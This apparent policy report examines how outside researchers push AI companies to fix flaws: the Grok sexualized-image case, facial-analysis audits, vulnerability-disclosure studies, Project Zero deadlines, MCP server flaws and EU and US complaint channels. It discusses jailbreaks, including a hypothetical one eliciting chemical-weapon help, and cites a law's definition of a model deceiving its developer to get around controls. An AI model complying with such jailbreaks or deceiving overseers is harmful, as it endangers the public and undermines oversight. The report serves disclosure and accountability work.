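| 14–15 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X bars its Grok account from showing real people in revealing clothing |

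Ofcom's deadline is the most likely explanation for the timing of the paywall. Mann (2026), in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, reports that Ofcom contacted X on January 5 and demanded a response by January 9. But X was also under pressure from France, India and the Commission that week, so its decision can't be attributed to Ofcom alone.

The paywall reduced the number of images but did not stop people from making them. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. In AI Forensics' view, X had turned the restriction into a paid feature. Musk meanwhile called the criticism an "excuse for censorship", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026).

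The ban on revealing clothing went further. It came after two countries had blocked Grok and as two formal investigations were starting. California probably wasn't the main cause. AI Forensics retested on January 13 and 14 and found that the share of people shown in minimal attire had dropped from about half to under 10%, so X had probably changed something before it announced the ban. CCDH's estimate came out a week later, so it can't have caused either restriction.

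Retesting also showed gaps in X's restrictions. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account now mostly ignored requests for bikini images but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's app or website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations from there and found mostly nudity and sexual acts, including fake images of politicians and of people who appeared to be minors. It passed the material to French regulators. On January 20, Grok could still make sexualized images of individuals.

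Reuters later tested Grok again and still got sexualized images, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports this result but doesn't say when the tests took place. The restrictions on X still helped somewhat. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* concluded from the data that even basic safeguards can reduce this kind of abuse.

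| Fact | Koltai's finding | The New Year images |
|---|---|---|
| Date of first report | By May 6, 2025 | By January 2, 2026 |
| Form of rejection | No comment | Automatic reply |
| Route taken | Press | Press, public counts, regulators |
| Time to a substantive reply | None known | About 13 days |
| Time to a fix | Soon after the article, but it did not last | Partial on X after about two weeks; none on the app or website by January 20 |

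### The investigations by December 2026

Ofcom welcomed X's changes on January 15 but continued its investigation. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, AI images shared on a social network count as user content, but the law firm Katten explains that some standalone chatbots fall outside the act. On February 3, Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert. Two weeks later, Ofcom announced an audit of Grok on X, using its own accounts and devices.

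In October, Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law. It had found that some users could see pornography on X without verifying their age. X changed its systems, and Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it can impose a fine.

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and had called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" in one of them. The case was still open on December 3. The EU has fined X €120 million, but that fine was for breaking transparency rules (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

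By March, French prosecutors suspected that Musk had encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* notes that Britain's data protection regulator also opened an investigation. India ordered X to review Grok's technology and report back, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

In the United States, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI, acknowledging its recent changes and asking for specific information, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that some of them had already met the company. No outside researcher is known to have done so. The progress of California's own investigation is unclear. In March, a group of Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, alleging that people had used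 its tools to make nude images of them (Prism's *Legal Loopholes and Embrace of AI* summarizes the complaint).

Deadlines, blocks and the threat of an investigation brought the fastest results. X changed Grok's account within two weeks, but the investigations have been much slower. Eleven months later, neither Ofcom nor the Commission is known to have ruled on whether the company broke the law.

### The EU ban on nudification tools

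An EU ban on "nudification" tools, AI systems that undress people in photos, began to apply on December 2, 2026. It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The EU added the ban to the AI Act, its main law on AI, through an amendment that took effect in July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA. She argues that every version of Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should already have assessed the risks. If she is right, the Commission could have acted against all of Grok without the ban, which will itself need a regulator willing to enforce it. AI Forensics read the law differently in January. It said that the DSA did not cover Grok's app and website, and that this let harmful features survive there while X came under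 pressure. On that reading, the ban fills a gap, because the AI Act applies to AI systems wherever people use them.

### Why regulators acted on these images

In their August letter, the groups cited laws in 38 states against AI-generated intimate images and wrote to 145 offices, but no enforcement is known to have followed before January. Existing law and a long list of regulators were therefore not enough. By January there were also real victims and images anyone could see.

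Because Grok posted in public, outsiders could count its output without the company's help. AI Forensics went from collecting the data to publishing in about three days. X could still restrict this access, however. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X blocked research into such images by AlgorithmWatch, another nonprofit. The requests were short and ordinary and needed no jailbreak, so xAI could hardly argue that the problem was impossible to reproduce or that only a skilled attacker could cause it.

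The victims could also speak for themselves. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, told Fortune (2026) that users had made sexualized pictures of her, including some that she said showed her as a minor. Regulators could use existing laws to ask whether X had spread illegal pictures, so they didn't have to decide what counts as a flaw in an AI model.

Pressure from several countries at once probably helped too, since X could not settle the matter by satisfying one government. But the restrictions came so close together that nobody can measure how much each regulator contributed.

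Many serious safety reports have none of these advantages. Barton-Cooper's jailbreak had no known victim and was too dangerous to publish. If Dana's assistant recommended a dangerous dose, the patient might never learn that the advice was wrong, and outsiders couldn't check how often this happened because other people's conversations are private. Although discrimination is often illegal, bias can be just as hard to detect, because applicants unfairly rejected by a hiring system usually can't see how it scored the others.

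## Measured effects of publicity: facial analysis audits and software disclosure

In the Grok case, nobody can separate the effect of publicity from that of government pressure. A few studies come closer to isolating the effect of publicity by comparing companies or flaws that were publicized with others that weren't. The most useful ones cover facial analysis products in 2017 and 2018 and ordinary software in the early 2000s, and both found faster improvement after publication. The evidence on recent AI products is thinner and easier to misread, mainly because researchers often wait for a fix before they publish.

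### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, audited three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photo. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its version as Face++. Existing sets of test photos showed mostly lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru made their own from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labeled each portrait by gender and skin tone and ran the set through each product.

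Overall, the products were right about 88% to 94% of the time. Their error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The researchers gave the companies the results before publicly naming the companies in February 2018, much as security researchers do in coordinated disclosure.

Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, then measured what had changed. In August 2018 they ran the same photos through the three products again, and also through products from Amazon and Kairos, two companies the first audit hadn't named.

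| Company | Named in first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 | All photos, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini found that the error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, more than for any other group. The relative reductions varied more widely, with IBM roughly halving its error rate for this group and Microsoft eliminating nearly all of its errors.

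The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks. Nobody had tested their products on these photos in 2017, so it isn't known how much Amazon had improved by August 2018, if at all. The researchers also didn't choose at random which companies to name, and IBM, the worst performer among the named companies, ended up only 5.5 points better than Kairos.

The before-and-after change at the named companies is better evidence. All three made their largest gains on the group that the audit had singled out, which would be unlikely if they were only making routine updates. Publicity may not explain all of the improvement, though, because IBM said it had been working on its new version for almost a year before the audit came out.

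IBM's case also shows why outsiders need to retest. The company ran its own version of the audit on the new product and announced an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. The two tests used different photos and settings, so IBM's figure wasn't necessarily wrong, but anyone relying on it would have thought the problem was almost solved.

### Amazon's rejection and the pause in police sales

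Amazon was selling its Rekognition software to police forces when newspapers reported that it misidentified the gender of almost a third of darker-skinned women and made no errors on lighter-skinned men. Amazon rejected the finding in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran AI at its cloud business, argued that the researchers had tested the wrong thing, because guessing someone's gender is facial analysis, while police use facial recognition, which checks whether two photos show the same person. He also said that the researchers had used an outdated version, and that Amazon told police to accept only matches in which the software was at least 99% confident.

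Wood was right that these are different tasks and that an error rate on one doesn't apply to the other. But Amazon sold both in the same product, and customers could use the gender feature whether or not police did. The advice about confidence wasn't much protection either, since a sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition told the news site Gizmodo that it didn't set a threshold.

In April 2019, dozens of AI researchers published an open letter that answered Amazon's objections and asked it to stop selling Rekognition to police. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In December, the US standards agency NIST published a large study of facial recognition algorithms and found that many made more false matches for some racial groups than for others. Amazon had not submitted its software for that study, and it kept selling Rekognition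 to police.

Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of Rekognition on June 10, 2020. By then the audit's results had been public for almost 17 months, and the more immediate cause was the protests over the police killing of George Floyd on May 25. Two days before Amazon's announcement, IBM had said it was leaving the facial recognition business. The American Civil Liberties Union had also campaigned against Rekognition since 2018, when it showed the software wrongly matching 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. In its announcement, Amazon said that Congress seemed ready to pass rules and that a year might give lawmakers time to do so, but it did not accept the audit's findings.

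The audit probably mattered, because campaigners already had measured evidence when the protests began. But the evidence and the letter had not persuaded Amazon by themselves. The pause restricted who could use the product but did not fix the reported errors.

In May 2021 Amazon extended the pause until further notice. The pause covers only comparing faces in criminal investigations, and in January 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search images for things such as weapons. Microsoft, which had the lowest error rate in the retest, announced in 2022 that it would stop offering gender guesses.

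### How disclosure changed the speed of software patches

Five companies are too few to show how publicity works in general, but software security has far more cases. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues studied how quickly companies released patches before and after a vulnerability became public (*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, 2010). They combined records from CERT/CC, the coordinator that eventually got Kuszmar's report to OpenAI, with records from SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities.

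*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), a conference version of the study, reported that disclosure made companies 137% more likely to patch and that immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

The 137% refers to the hazard rate, the chance that something happens in a given period if it hasn't happened already. If 100 reported flaws are unpatched at the start of a week and companies patch 10 of them that week, the hazard rate for the week is 10%. If the rate stays at 10%, companies patch 9 of the remaining 90 the next week, and they have patched about 34 of the original 100 after four weeks.

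Now suppose that all 100 flaws had been public from the start and that this raised the weekly rate by 137%, to 23.7%. Companies would patch 66 of them in four weeks instead of 34. After ten weeks they would have patched 93 instead of 65, so the gap would already be closing. A 137% higher hazard rate therefore means that users wait less time for patches, not that companies eventually patch 137% more flaws.

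Researchers use hazard rates because they can account for flaws that remain unpatched when the study ends and flaws that become public partway through. An unpatched flaw counts for the weeks researchers observed it. A flaw that becomes public after two months counts as private for those two months and public from then on, so if the company patches it before publication, researchers don't attribute the patch to publicity.

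Arora and colleagues also found that companies patched severe flaws sooner, and that open-source projects were quicker than companies with closed code. Companies responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. The researchers suggest that CERT/CC had better contacts and that its analysis helped the companies. It may also have taken on the more serious cases, since it can decline the rest.

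A reanalysis of data that the team released shows how much the results depend on such differences. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted vulnerabilities from 2001 to 2003 and found that companies took longer to patch the public ones. It suggested that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that companies repair those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch than public ones, or 63% longer in a later version of the model.

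That conclusion seems to have the sign backwards. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means a higher hazard rate, and so a faster patch. The coefficient is positive for open-source projects, which fits their patching faster, and for severe flaws, which fits companies repairing those first. It is also positive for private reporting. If the post describes its variables correctly, the 35% means that companies patched privately reported flaws at a higher rate, even after the adjustment. The model explains little of the variation in patch times, so it isn't strong evidence in either direction. But it doesn't confirm the published result, and people who cite the 137% should treat that figure as one careful estimate from the era of boxed software.

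### Project Zero's 90-day deadlines

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in products from Google and other companies, has applied the same disclosure rule to more than 2,000 reports. The team tells the company privately and publishes the details after 90 days, twice CERT/CC's default, whether or not there is a patch. If the company releases a patch in time, the team waits 30 days after the release to publish the details, so that users can install the patch. Since February 2015, companies that promise a patch within 14 days after the deadline can get a short extension.

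Google Project Zero (2019) has kept updating its FAQ, and the newest lifetime figures are from July 29, 2025. The team counts 2,131 vulnerabilities and says that companies fixed 95.5% of them within the deadline. It published the other 95 before users could get a patch.

The extension contributes a lot to the high rate. Since it became available, companies have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 vulnerabilities (85%) within 90 days and another 238 in the following two weeks. Subtracting these from the lifetime totals shows that companies fixed 83% of the 204 earlier vulnerabilities within 90 days. Google (2015) similarly reported that 85% of the 154 bugs fixed by then had been fixed within 90 days. The share of patches ready by day 90 has therefore barely changed in a decade, which suggests that many companies work to whatever deadline they have.

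The 95.5% also covers only reports marked "New" or "Fixed". It leaves out those marked "WontFix", which the company has declined to fix and which matter most to someone whose report has been rejected. Schoen (2022) included them in a count of 376 reports from 2019 to 2021. Companies had fixed 351 and refused to fix only 14 (under 4%), and the other 11 were still open.

When a company rejects a report, Project Zero publishes the details straight away and adds its own technical assessment of the company's answer. It reasons that a company that says a bug isn't a security problem has no grounds for keeping it secret. The team says companies now sort its reports more carefully as a result.

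Project Zero's record doesn't prove that deadlines cause fixes, because it has no comparable group of reports without deadlines. Its best evidence is a comparison with earlier years. Its researchers had previously let companies choose the date for more than ten years, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Under the deadlines, one company's responses got 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But the team also believes that some companies put its reports ahead of other people's, so part of its gain may come from longer waits for researchers who set no deadline. A graduate student who sets a deadline also doesn't have Google's name behind it.

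### Alt Security and the flaws still waiting

The newest figures on AI products seem to strongly support publicity. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, November 2026) reports dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI assistants to other programs. An MCP server is software that lets an assistant use a particular tool, such as a company's files or its cloud account. Most of the flaws were in how developers had built these servers, not in the standard.

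Alt Security said that developers had fixed all five flaws it had published but had not yet fixed many of the dozens it had reported privately. The firm is the only source for both claims, and it sells security services. Even if the claims are accurate, they don't show that publishing a flaw gets it fixed.

One of the published flaws was in a server from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and let the researchers bypass some of its access checks. AWS announced the flaw itself on October 27, thanked Yuval Elbar of Alt Security for reporting it and told customers to upgrade. The fix was therefore available about four weeks before Newsweek ran its article.

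Security researchers normally wait for a fix before they publish. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes an attack on a popular server that connects assistants to Atlassian's workplace software, and tells users which version fixes the vulnerabilities. The researchers call these the first vulnerabilities they "can publish" and say that other findings are still in coordinated disclosure. A reader who looked only at Pluto's published work would see only fixed vulnerabilities, because the open cases haven't been published yet.

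Suppose a firm privately reports 40 flaws, developers fix 10, and the firm then publishes 5 of the fixed ones. All 5 published flaws are fixed, compared with 5 of the 35 unpublished ones (14%). Publicity appears very effective, even though every fix came before publication and would have happened without it.

The error can also run in the other direction, because some researchers publish when a company has refused to act. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* describes three vulnerabilities, including one that Microsoft had rejected, saying the software was working as intended. Mindgard published the Cursor flaw after months of silence. If most published flaws were like these, publicity would look useless because they would be the hardest to get fixed.

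The best protection against both errors is to set the publication date before anyone knows whether there will be a fix, as Project Zero does. Since July 2025, as an experiment, the team has also announced each report within about a week of sending it. Each announcement gives the names of the company and product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but no technical details (Willis, 2025). The list of these announcements, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, was still growing in November 2026, when it included reports to Apple with deadlines in late January 2027. Reports stay listed even when a company refuses to fix the flaw or calls it intended behavior. Readers can therefore count the failures as well as the successes, which they couldn't do with a list that a company compiled after the fixes were in.

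Reporting the same flaw to several companies at once would also help, because differences between flaws could not then explain why some companies fixed it and others didn't. The research on MCP comes close to this. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX Security traced one weakness through many products, ran commands on six companies' live services and went through more than 30 private disclosures. The work produced ten CVE entries. To compare the companies, researchers would also need to know when each one got the report, when it fixed the flaw and when the flaw became public.

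Sometimes flawed software has no active developer to pressure. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding assistants install abandoned servers they recall from their training data. Severe flaws in these servers stay unpatched because the developers have moved on. Publishing such a flaw can still warn users, and it might persuade the makers of the coding assistants to block the server.

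### From software patches to model behavior

*Gender Shades* is the best evidence that publicity can improve model behavior as well as software security. It also weakens the claim that behavioral flaws are too diffuse to fix, since three companies made large improvements within months. But their products were easy to measure because each gave one of two answers about a photo, which researchers could mark right or wrong. Occasional dangerous dose recommendations from an assistant are harder to measure, because the assistant answers in free text and patients all word their questions differently. Someone would first have to build a test set equivalent to the 1,270 portraits used in *Gender Shades*.

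A company can improve its score on a fixed test more than it improves its product. The researchers had described how they chose their portraits, so any of the companies could have collected similar ones for training. That would have made its product more accurate for people who resembled the members of parliament and were photographed in good lighting, but it might have helped less with blurred images from security cameras.

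The software studies also treat a patch as something that either exists or doesn't, but a behavioral flaw can be partly fixed. IBM halved its error rate for darker-skinned women, but the new rate was still 17%. Calculating a hazard rate for behavioral flaws would require agreement on how low an error rate counts as fixed, and companies and researchers would have good reason to disagree. The date of a fix is also less final because the flaw can return, as it did after Grok briefly refused to undress women.

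Project Zero's case for publishing unpatched flaws is much weaker for jailbreaks. The team argues that its disclosures give attackers little help, because each one usually covers a single step of an attack, and turning it into a working attack takes skill and money. It also says that attackers who use published flaws prefer the ones that need little extra work. Jailbreaks often need little, since the attacker may only have to paste in some text, and the planted git.exe flaw in Cursor also needed little.

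When an AI company changes a model on its own servers, every user gets the new version at once, so nobody needs the 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing patches. People who run MCP servers on their own machines still need time to install them.

The number of reports may matter more than any of this. Elbar told Newsweek that his team's search for flaws took three days once they used AI. Noa Hen, a co-founder of Alt Security, said businesses get so many warnings that "they can't fix it all". A deadline or a news story gets a company to fix one flaw before others, and the 137% figure comes from a period when few flaws had that advantage. If AI lets every researcher send hundreds of reports, each with a deadline, companies will again have to choose which to fix.

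Announcing a report without revealing its contents might be the most useful part of Project Zero's practice for people who find dangerous jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper could have announced that xAI had a report of a universal jailbreak and named a date by which he expected an answer. Nobody has measured whether such a notice would get a faster reply from an AI company, but it would put the date of the report on record before the company responded.

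## Complaints to regulators: the EU AI Office, US states and Britain

CERT/CC, journalists and Project Zero can only put pressure on a company, but some regulators can order it to change a product. The European Union's AI Office can inspect a company's premises, order changes and impose fines, and anyone may send it a complaint. But its complaint form doesn't cover the rules most relevant to a jailbreak that helps people make weapons. California accepts reports from the public, though mostly about harm that has already happened, and Britain has no AI regulator. None of these authorities seems to have published how many outside complaints about AI flaws it has received or acted on.

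Suppose Dana finds a jailbreak that gets a popular chatbot to explain how to make a chemical weapon. The company that runs the chatbot and developed its model closes her report as out of scope. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the jailbreak to hurt people.

### The AI Office's three channels

The European Commission's AI Office enforces parts of the AI Act, which has separate rules for models and systems. A model is the trained program that generates output, while a system is the product people use, such as a chatbot or an image editor. The public can complain to the AI Office about systems, but not about a company's failure to meet its duties as a developer of general-purpose models.

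Any person or organization can complain through the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. Latvia's central bank says complainants need no professional connection to the company. They must give their name and contact details, say which country the incident happened in and describe how the company allegedly broke the act. The AI Office gives them a reference number, treats the complaint as confidential and tells them if the subject is outside its remit. It doesn't promise to investigate or to explain its decision.

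Dana's complaint would probably fail because the tool excludes Articles 53 to 55, which set out what developers of general-purpose models must do. Under those articles, developers of the most advanced models have to evaluate them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The act's preamble includes help with chemical weapons among these risks, so a company that ignores a working chemical weapons jailbreak may be neglecting its duties.

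A company that builds its product on another developer's model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) to allege that the developer has broken Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act. The company must give its name, explain why it qualifies and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the allegation. Limiting the channel to these companies makes sense for the technical documents that developers owe them, but less sense for safety duties, because a chemical attack aided by a model could hurt people who have no business with its developer.

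Outside researchers can't use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts anonymous reports about models and systems only from people with a professional connection to the company. These include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, as Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI*, the AI Office's powers to protect these people from retaliation began in August 2026 but don't extend to workers in the United States.

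| Route in the EU | Who can use it | Subject | Name required | What the authority must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office complaints tool | Anyone | Systems the AI Office supervises | Yes | Say if the complaint is outside its remit |
| AI Office channel for companies | Companies building on another company's model | Duties of model developers | Yes | Examine the information and say if the complaint is ineligible |
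| AI Office whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to the company | Models and systems | No | No stated duty to investigate, but whistleblowers can follow progress in a secure inbox |
| National authority | Anyone | Other AI systems | Depends on the country | Take the complaint into account |
| Scientific panel alert | The panel itself | Models that pose a specific risk at EU level | Not applicable | Inform a board of national representatives before using its powers |

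Dana could give her evidence to a company that uses the model and ask it to complain, but PPC Land points out that the company would be signing a complaint against a supplier it depends on. Dana might even qualify to complain herself by releasing a small app built on the model, but it's unclear how substantial a product the Commission would expect.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

Under Article 85 of the AI Act, anyone with grounds to think a company has broken the act can complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks whether products follow the rules (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 85*). The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article doesn't require it to investigate or reach a decision on each one.

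An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 changed where many complaints go, though it kept Article 85 as it was. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office alone now supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying model, and systems that belong to very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, courts and products with their own EU safety laws. A researcher with a complaint about ChatGPT or an AI feature on Instagram therefore has one office to write to instead of 27 national ones.

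The amendment also gave the AI Office more ways to respond to a complaint. It may use its powers even before opening a formal investigation. It can demand information, inspect and seal offices, and order a company to provide access to a system and explain how it works. If it finds a violation, it can order the company to comply within a set period and impose a fine. According to PPC Land, the maximum fine for most violations is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A company that still refuses to comply may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office must also publish its decisions and name the company.

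These powers help a researcher only if the flaw breaks a rule that already applies. The clearest case is the new ban on "nudification" tools. It covers systems that foreseeably and reproducibly make such images without adequate safeguards, which must include measures to correct "observed or reported misuse". The preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that companies should take reasonable corrective measures when someone reports a way around their protections. An ignored report can therefore become evidence of a violation. A researcher could attach to a complaint the original report, the company's rejection and a new test showing that the system still makes the images.

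Dana has no comparable rule to cite against the chatbot itself. The assistant that recommends dangerous doses is also a poor subject for a complaint for now. If it counted as a medical device, a national authority would normally supervise it, and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products of this kind don't apply until August 2028.

Complaining also carries a risk for researchers who want to keep their names from the company, such as a student who needs an account with it to continue her research, because companies under investigation have a right to see much of the AI Office's file. The Commission published draft rules on this access in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock on Google* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only a company's outside advisers would get access. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement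 Proceedings* (2026) supports most of the draft but asks for stronger protection of people who give the Commission information.

Under the same draft, the AI Office would have five years to impose a fine, counted from the violation or, if the violation continues, from its end. Any of six kinds of investigative step would restart the period, up to a maximum of ten years. A complaint could therefore lead to a penalty long after the company has replaced the model.

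### National authorities and the scientific panel

National authorities still supervise most other AI systems, such as an app one company builds on another's model. They can examine documents, training data and source code, require corrections and impose penalties, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. But a researcher may have trouble finding the right one. Member states had to appoint their authorities by August 2, 2025, yet as of April 2026 the Commission listed a contact point for only 8 of the 27 countries. Three of those appointments still needed final national approval.

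Persuading a national authority may also be a better way to reach the AI Office than complaining to it directly. An authority with good reason to suspect a violation can ask the AI Office to assess a system it supervises. The AI Office must then say within four months whether it will use its powers, and give its reasons if it won't. People who complain directly have no right to a decision by that deadline or to reasons. The national authority can decline to make the request, though. The procedure also covers only systems, so it probably wouldn't help Dana.

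Her finding is better suited to the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter, but it doesn't have to. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, a simple majority of the panel's members must support an alert, which means 31 people if all 60 seats are filled.

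Dana can't issue an alert, but she could write to a member of the scientific panel, who can help start one. The European Commission's *AI Act Scientific Panel* lists the members by name, including Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the essay about xAI's silence. The panel can use information it has gathered itself, so nothing obvious prevents a member from raising a researcher's finding. However, this approach is informal, and Dana has no right to have her finding considered. Members have also signed confidentiality declarations, so she might never learn what the panel concluded about her evidence.

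### How the AI Office has used its powers so far

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

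By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report that the questions covered how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The incidents had already made headlines worldwide, so the Commission didn't need a complaint to learn about them. Three civil society groups, joined by researchers and members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to ensure that stronger measures followed, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

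Dana has little to lose by writing to the AI Office anyway, since it can question model developers on its own initiative. Its staff might recognize the danger and ask the company about it. But her message would only be a tip, so she would not have even the limited rights of a complainant, and a small team may have many tips to read. US officials acted on the Fable 5 jailbreak about a day after Amazon's chief executive called, without requiring a form.

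### California's reporting portal

California's SB 53 is a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) to take reports of "critical safety incidents" from the public as well as from developers. The public can report confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Reports must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law doesn't require the sender's name.

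The definition of an incident is much narrower than the name suggests. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, gives four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

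A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Dana's jailbreak might create such a risk, but it isn't an incident until someone uses it to cause harm. Only deception by a model can count as an incident before any harm occurs, and her chatbot just answered a question. The company could also argue that the information in the answer was already publicly available in a substantially similar form, which the law excludes.

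She could submit a report anyway. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. It can pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the reporting provisions give it no power to order a fix. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it's unclear what will follow from the reports. The law also gives no protection from retaliation to outside firms that evaluate models.

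Outsiders will learn little about how the portal works in practice. California's public records law doesn't apply to the reports, and CalMatters (2025) reported that even lawmakers may receive copies with trade secrets removed. The state will publish anonymous, combined figures each year, with the first set due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The figures will cover only incidents that the office has reviewed, so if it leaves most public reports unread, those reports may not be counted.

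Another part of SB 53 may be more useful to Dana because it bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company says that its safeguards reliably block help with chemical weapons, she could send California's attorney general her test results and the rejected report. The law excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but that defense is harder to make once the company has received evidence that a statement is wrong. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the office can decide not to.

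An outsider's report can also affect the company's duties. SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state. If Dana reported an event that met the definition, her dated email could help prove when the company knew about it. When developers release a new frontier model, SB 53 also requires them to publish a way for people to contact them, but it doesn't require them to answer.

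### New York, Illinois and consumer protection complaints

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027, so researchers couldn't yet use either to file a complaint in December 2026. Their main reporting duties fall on companies. In New York, large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor might notice that a company ignored a serious warning, but only if the company kept the warning and the audit covers it. It's unclear whether either state will give researchers a reporting portal like California's.

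Consumer protection laws against unfair and deceptive business practices also apply to companies too small for SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general enforce these laws. Anyone can file a report on the FTC's website, and attorneys general generally take complaints from consumers too. The FTC uses reports to find patterns and choose cases but doesn't resolve individual complaints. If officials take up a case, a settlement or court order can require the company to change its practices.

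Dana would need to present her technical finding as a consumer complaint. Suppose the company advertises that its chatbot refuses to help with weapons, but her jailbreak works nine times out of ten. She could argue that the advertisement is deceptive and use the rejected report to show that the company knew about the problem. If the company made no such promise, she would have to show that the product unfairly harms consumers, which is harder when the danger is mainly to other people. The dangerous medicine dose is a more natural consumer case because the bad advice hurts the person who receives it.

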